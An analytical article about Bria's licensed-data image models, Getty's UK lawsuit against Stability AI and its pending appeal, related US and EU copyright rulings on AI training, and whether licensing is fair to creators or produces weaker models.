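Bria has close ties to Getty Images, which brought the best-known lawsuit over image generators, *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Bria isn't a party to the case. Getty licensed pictures to Bria for training and became a minority investor in 2022, according to Digiday's *Startup debuts new AI models trained on Getty Images and other content*. Getty didn't disclose the amount, though its accounts for the third quarter of that year list a $2 million minority investment. Early in 2023 it sued Stability AI, whose image generator, Stable Diffusion, had learned from pictures scraped from the web. The lawsuit is consistent with the Bria deal, because Getty objects to training without permission and sells permission to companies that ask. Getty also has a small financial interest in the success of Bria's approach.

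If courts allow anyone to train on scraped pictures, they would largely remove the legal risk that some customers choose Bria for its licences to avoid.

### Bria's campaign against fair use

In the United States, AI companies' main defence is fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider, among other things, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. In early 2025 OpenAI and Google lobbied the US government to treat AI training as fair use. Bria opposed them in *America's AI Crossroads*, a submission to the government signed by Vered Horesh, the company's chief of strategic AI partnerships.

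Horesh asked the government to reject broad fair-use exemptions, favour models trained on licensed data in its purchasing and set up a voluntary certification scheme for them. She also wanted to deny copyright protection to works generated by models whose developers rely on fair use. All four measures would make Bria's products more attractive than its rivals'.

Her best argument is that it's unfair for AI companies to pay for chips and engineers but get creators' work for nothing. Her national security argument is weaker. She said a licensing requirement would keep American culture out of the hands of foreign competitors, but she also said Chinese companies already scrape it aggressively, and an American rule would do little to stop scraping in China. Bria itself later built FIBO with an Alibaba component, and Bria can't trace the pictures used to train that component.

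### What the UK court decided

In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), Getty alleged that Stability had scraped millions of its pictures. Stability admitted using at least some of them, and accepted that one of its source datasets contained about 12.3 million items from Getty's websites. But the High Court of Justice judge, Joanna Smith, did not rule on whether the training was lawful. Getty had dropped that claim shortly before closing arguments because it had no evidence that Stability trained the model in the UK. It also dropped its copyright claim over the model's outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced Getty's examples.

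This left secondary infringement, which in UK law is liability for importing or dealing in an infringing copy that someone else made. An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that if Stability had trained Stable Diffusion in the UK, it would have infringed copyright by copying Getty's pictures to produce the model weights. On this argument, the weights were an infringing copy that Stability couldn't bring into the country.

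Stability replied that only a physical object could be an "article". Smith disagreed because the law protects electronic copies, people now keep them in the cloud, and authors would lose protection if traders could avoid the rules by never using a disk.

Getty lost on the other half of the phrase because Smith held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point, even briefly, and that Stable Diffusion's weights never had. The weights held patterns learned from the pictures. An expert illustrated this with file sizes. One dataset took up about 220 terabytes, more than 60,000 times as much as the 3.44 gigabytes needed for the weights of some early versions.

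The file sizes show that a model can't store all its training pictures, but the experts agreed that Stable Diffusion could memorise individual ones and produce near-identical versions of them. Getty had no evidence that this had happened to its own pictures and didn't argue that it had. A photographer with such evidence could bring a stronger case.

Getty did win a small part of its trade mark claim, because some early versions of the model had generated pictures with imitation Getty or iStock watermarks. Smith called these findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope". Getty Images (2025) stressed that she had held the model's provider responsible for the watermarks, rather than the user who typed the prompt. Licensed training should help, since an agency can supply files without watermarks, and a model is unlikely to generate a watermark that wasn't in its training data.

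Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement in December 2025. She wrote in her reasons that reasonable lawyers may differ on the meaning of "infringing copy" (High Court of Justice, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). She refused Stability permission to appeal on the trade marks. The Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for the week of 9 November 2026, and judgments in such cases often take weeks or months.

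### What the appeal could change for Bria

Neither court has considered Bria's models, so the effects in this table are inferences from the arguments in the case. They concern only secondary infringement by a business that downloads a model in the UK.

| Result of the appeal | Model trained on scraped pictures | Bria's model |
|---|---|---|
| Stability wins because the weights contain no copy | No liability, unless the model has memorised protected works | The same |
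| Stability wins because an "article" must be physical | No liability for a download, even if the model has memorised works | The same |
| Getty wins | The whole model may be an infringing copy | The image model should be safe, but the outside components may not be |

The second row is possible because the appeal judges could agree with Smith's result for a different reason, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out. Either win for Stability would weaken Bria's sales pitch in Britain. A customer could download a model trained abroad on scraped pictures with little fear of this kind of claim, so Bria's advantage would lie mostly in its indemnity and what its models are less likely to generate.

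It would not make all scraping lawful in Britain. A company that trained a model there could still face the same kind of claim Getty dropped. Smith recorded in her December order that Getty had abandoned the claim, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided it.

If Getty wins, customers face legal risk as well as developers. The law covers anyone who possesses an infringing copy in the course of business and knows, or has reason to believe, that it infringes. An advertising agency that runs a model trained on scraped data on its own computers could fit that description. One that uses the same model through a website might not, because the weights stay on servers abroad, as Taylor Wessing notes. Licensed training would therefore matter most to customers who download Bria's weights.

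Those customers also download the text encoder and the VAE. Under Getty's reasoning, T5 would be an infringing copy if training it in Britain would have infringed copyright in the web pages it learned from, even though Bria had licensed every picture. Picture owners could make the same argument about the VAE in FIBO. A letter from a rightsholder with proof might give a customer "reason to believe" that a component infringes, but Bria's statement that it can't vouch for the components' training data is not evidence of infringement.

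Bria's exposure would still be much smaller than with a model trained entirely on scraped data, and a claimant would probably pursue the components' makers first. Bria could reduce this exposure by training its own VAE on its licensed pictures. Replacing the text encoder would be harder because it would require a very large amount of licensed text.

### The position in other courts

US courts had not settled whether unlicensed training is lawful by 5 November 2026, when Williams reviewed the cases in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). In June 2025, two federal judges in California accepted fair use defences for training on books, in *Bartz v Anthropic* and *Kadrey v Meta*, but *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that each decision depended on its own evidence. The *Bartz* judge dealt separately with Anthropic's library of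 pirated books, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

On 29 September 2026, an appeals court in Philadelphia ruled the other way in *Thomson Reuters v Ross Intelligence*. Ross had used summaries from Thomson Reuters' legal database to train a competing search engine. The ruling was the first by a US appeals court on fair use in AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). However, Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court took care to note that Ross's search engine didn't generate new content.

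Getty is also suing Stability in the US, where it can still argue that the training itself was unlawful. In late 2025 that case was before a federal court in northern California, which had not yet ruled, according to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*. Getty said it would use the UK court's findings of fact in the US case.

A Munich court ruled in November 2025 for GEMA, a society that collects royalties for musicians, against OpenAI. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, and it treated the memorised lyrics as copies, so it had the evidence that was missing in Getty's case. An adviser to the EU's highest court suggested in November 2026 that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion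 doesn't bind the judges.

### Bria as evidence in other companies' cases

Licensing deals could affect the fair use cases. If developers can buy pictures for training, a photographer can argue that a company that takes hers for free has deprived her of a sale. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the appeals court in *Ross* accepted this argument and ruled out fair use where a licensing market exists or is emerging. If later courts apply that to image generators, Bria's supplier contracts would be useful evidence against its competitors, though Shutterstock's deals with much larger AI companies would be better evidence.

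The obvious objection is that the argument is circular. It counts any unpaid use as a lost fee by assuming that the owner was entitled to one, which is what the court has to decide. The judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* refused to count lost training fees for roughly this reason. *AI Copyright Licensing*, from the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, calls this a "fatal" mistake because licensing markets already exist and are growing. CCIA's *AI and Copyrights* (2026) presents the technology industry's position that training is fair use, and looks to the pending lawsuits against OpenAI to settle the question.

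The circularity objection seems right about markets that exist only in theory. It is weaker when agencies are selling training licences every month, though some developers may have bought them just to avoid being sued.

Bria's account of this case is unreliable. In *The Thomson Reuters Decision*, a blog post about the first ruling against Ross, Bria said that Ross's system had produced near-identical versions of Thomson Reuters' summaries. In fact, the system found relevant court opinions, and the dispute was about copying the summaries to train it. Bria also described the licensing market as secondary, although no other part of the case helps Bria more. The post ended by offering customers a "risk-free, future-proof foundation", which no developer can promise while the law is changing this quickly.

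### Is licensing fairer to creators?

Edward Klaris, a media lawyer, told Digiday in 2023 that Bria's approach made sense ethically, legally and commercially. He expected businesses to prefer a compliant service, much as music listeners moved to Apple after Napster. Legal certainty is a good reason to choose a licensed-data model while the courts disagree, because a company planning a long advertising campaign can't wait for them to settle the question.

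The certainty depends on the archives' paperwork, which the Getty trial showed can be untidy. Smith had to examine sample contracts to decide whether Getty held exclusive licences from its photographers. Around 2017, Getty moved contributors to its iStock library onto new terms, and treated those who ignored the form as having accepted it after a certain date. She found too little evidence that two of the sampled photographers had signed the new terms, though she accepted that both had signed earlier ones. This affected the type of licence Getty held, but it doesn't mean that Getty had no right to license the pictures. Bria relies on warranties from archives that may keep similar records.

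Licensing also benefits creators unevenly. Emily Gould of the Institute of Art and Law writes that licensing deals are mostly made at the top of the market and largely benefit "multi-million-dollar businesses". In *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* (2026), she cites surveys by DACS, a British society that collects royalties for artists, in which 96% of visual artists said they had not given permission for AI training. Nearly two-thirds didn't know whether anyone had used their work. Their median income in 2024 was £12,500. Gould favours collective licences, under which a society like DACS would negotiate for all its members and pass on the fees.

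Payments through Bria are probably tiny. Digiday reported that Bria shared revenue equally with the owners and creators of the data, and described Adato generating a picture from the prompt "ocean sun", for which 621 training pictures would earn money. Actual shares vary with each picture's influence, but if the customer paid four cents, Bria's more recent price for a FIBO image, and half of that were divided equally among the 621 pictures, each would earn about three thousandths of a cent. A picture would have to contribute to some 31,000 such images to earn a dollar, before the agency took its cut.

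*AI Training, the Licensing Mirage, and Effective Alternatives to Support Creative Workers* (Slater, 2025) argues that creative workers shouldn't look to licensing for protection, and sums like these support that argument. A retailer can generate its beach scene with Bria instead of hiring a photographer, just as it could with Stable Diffusion. Bria bans mass-producing rival pictures, but ordinary use of the product can still replace a commission.

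George Strakhov, then a strategy chief at the advertising group DDB, praised Bria's payments in the same Digiday article but called them "a bit of a shim". He said that someone who sells an apple no longer has it, whereas an AI can learn from a photograph without taking anything from its owner. This also partly answers Horesh's comparison with chips, because two companies can't use the same chip at once but can train on the same picture. The answer is only partial because someone still has to pay for new photographs to be taken.

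Licensing is fairer than using pictures without paying for them, but the case for it as a way to support artists is weak at current prices. Licensing mainly gives archives a new source of income and customers a product with fewer copyright concerns.

### Are licensed-data models worse?

Critics of licensing also say it produces weaker models, because the web contains far more pictures than any company can license. Bria disputes this. In a blog post opposing OpenAI's and Google's lobbying, it wrote that models trained on well-vetted licensed data "consistently outperform" those trained on scraped material. But when Bria released a new image model in June 2025, Adato claimed only "equivalent performance".

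Bria gave no test results for the stronger claim. Several of the advantages it listed with that claim, such as less misinformation and less toxic language, matter more for chatbots than for image generators.

Bria made a more specific claim about its 2025 model, which has 4 billion weights. It said the model beat Adobe's Firefly 4.0 and matched Flux.1 Dev, which has about 12 billion weights and comes from the German company Black Forest Labs. This would be a good result for a model a third the size of Flux.1 Dev. But it is Bria's own assessment, and PetaPixel, which reported it, gave no scores, test prompts or number of judges. Flux.1 Dev had also been out for ten months by then, so the result is little evidence of how Bria's models compare with the leading ones at the end of 2026.

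Even if Bria's model clearly beat Flux, that wouldn't isolate the effect of licensing, because the two models also differ in size and design. A proper test would require training the same design twice, once on licensed pictures and once on scraped ones, and having people judge the results without knowing which was which. Bria's models are also an imperfect example of what licensed data can do alone, because they rely on text encoders trained on web data and captions written by AI.

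Many customers don't need the best model. A furniture shop that wants a plain room behind a sofa in a product photo may accept a slightly weaker image generator if its lawyers approve it faster, but a film studio that needs a particular visual style may not.

### Licensed and unlicensed AI in the same product

Companies are also mixing the two approaches. Adobe built Firefly's reputation on training with licensed and public-domain pictures, then in 2025 began to offer models from OpenAI, Google and Black Forest Labs in the same application. Bria Create also combines Bria's models with outside ones. In either product, whether an image is "commercially safe" now depends on which model the designer picks.

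In June 2026 Getty moved closer to the companies on the other side of the argument by agreeing to let OpenAI show Getty's pictures in ChatGPT's search results. The deal does not allow OpenAI to train on them, as Gould explains, and a user who wants to publish one must still buy a licence from Getty. The deal lets Getty earn money from an AI company without helping it build a competitor to Getty's own image generator, which Getty also markets as commercially safe.

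OpenAI can therefore truthfully say that it licenses pictures from Getty, while it defends unlicensed training in court. A buyer comparing OpenAI with Bria would need to ask what each company's licences allow it to do with the pictures.
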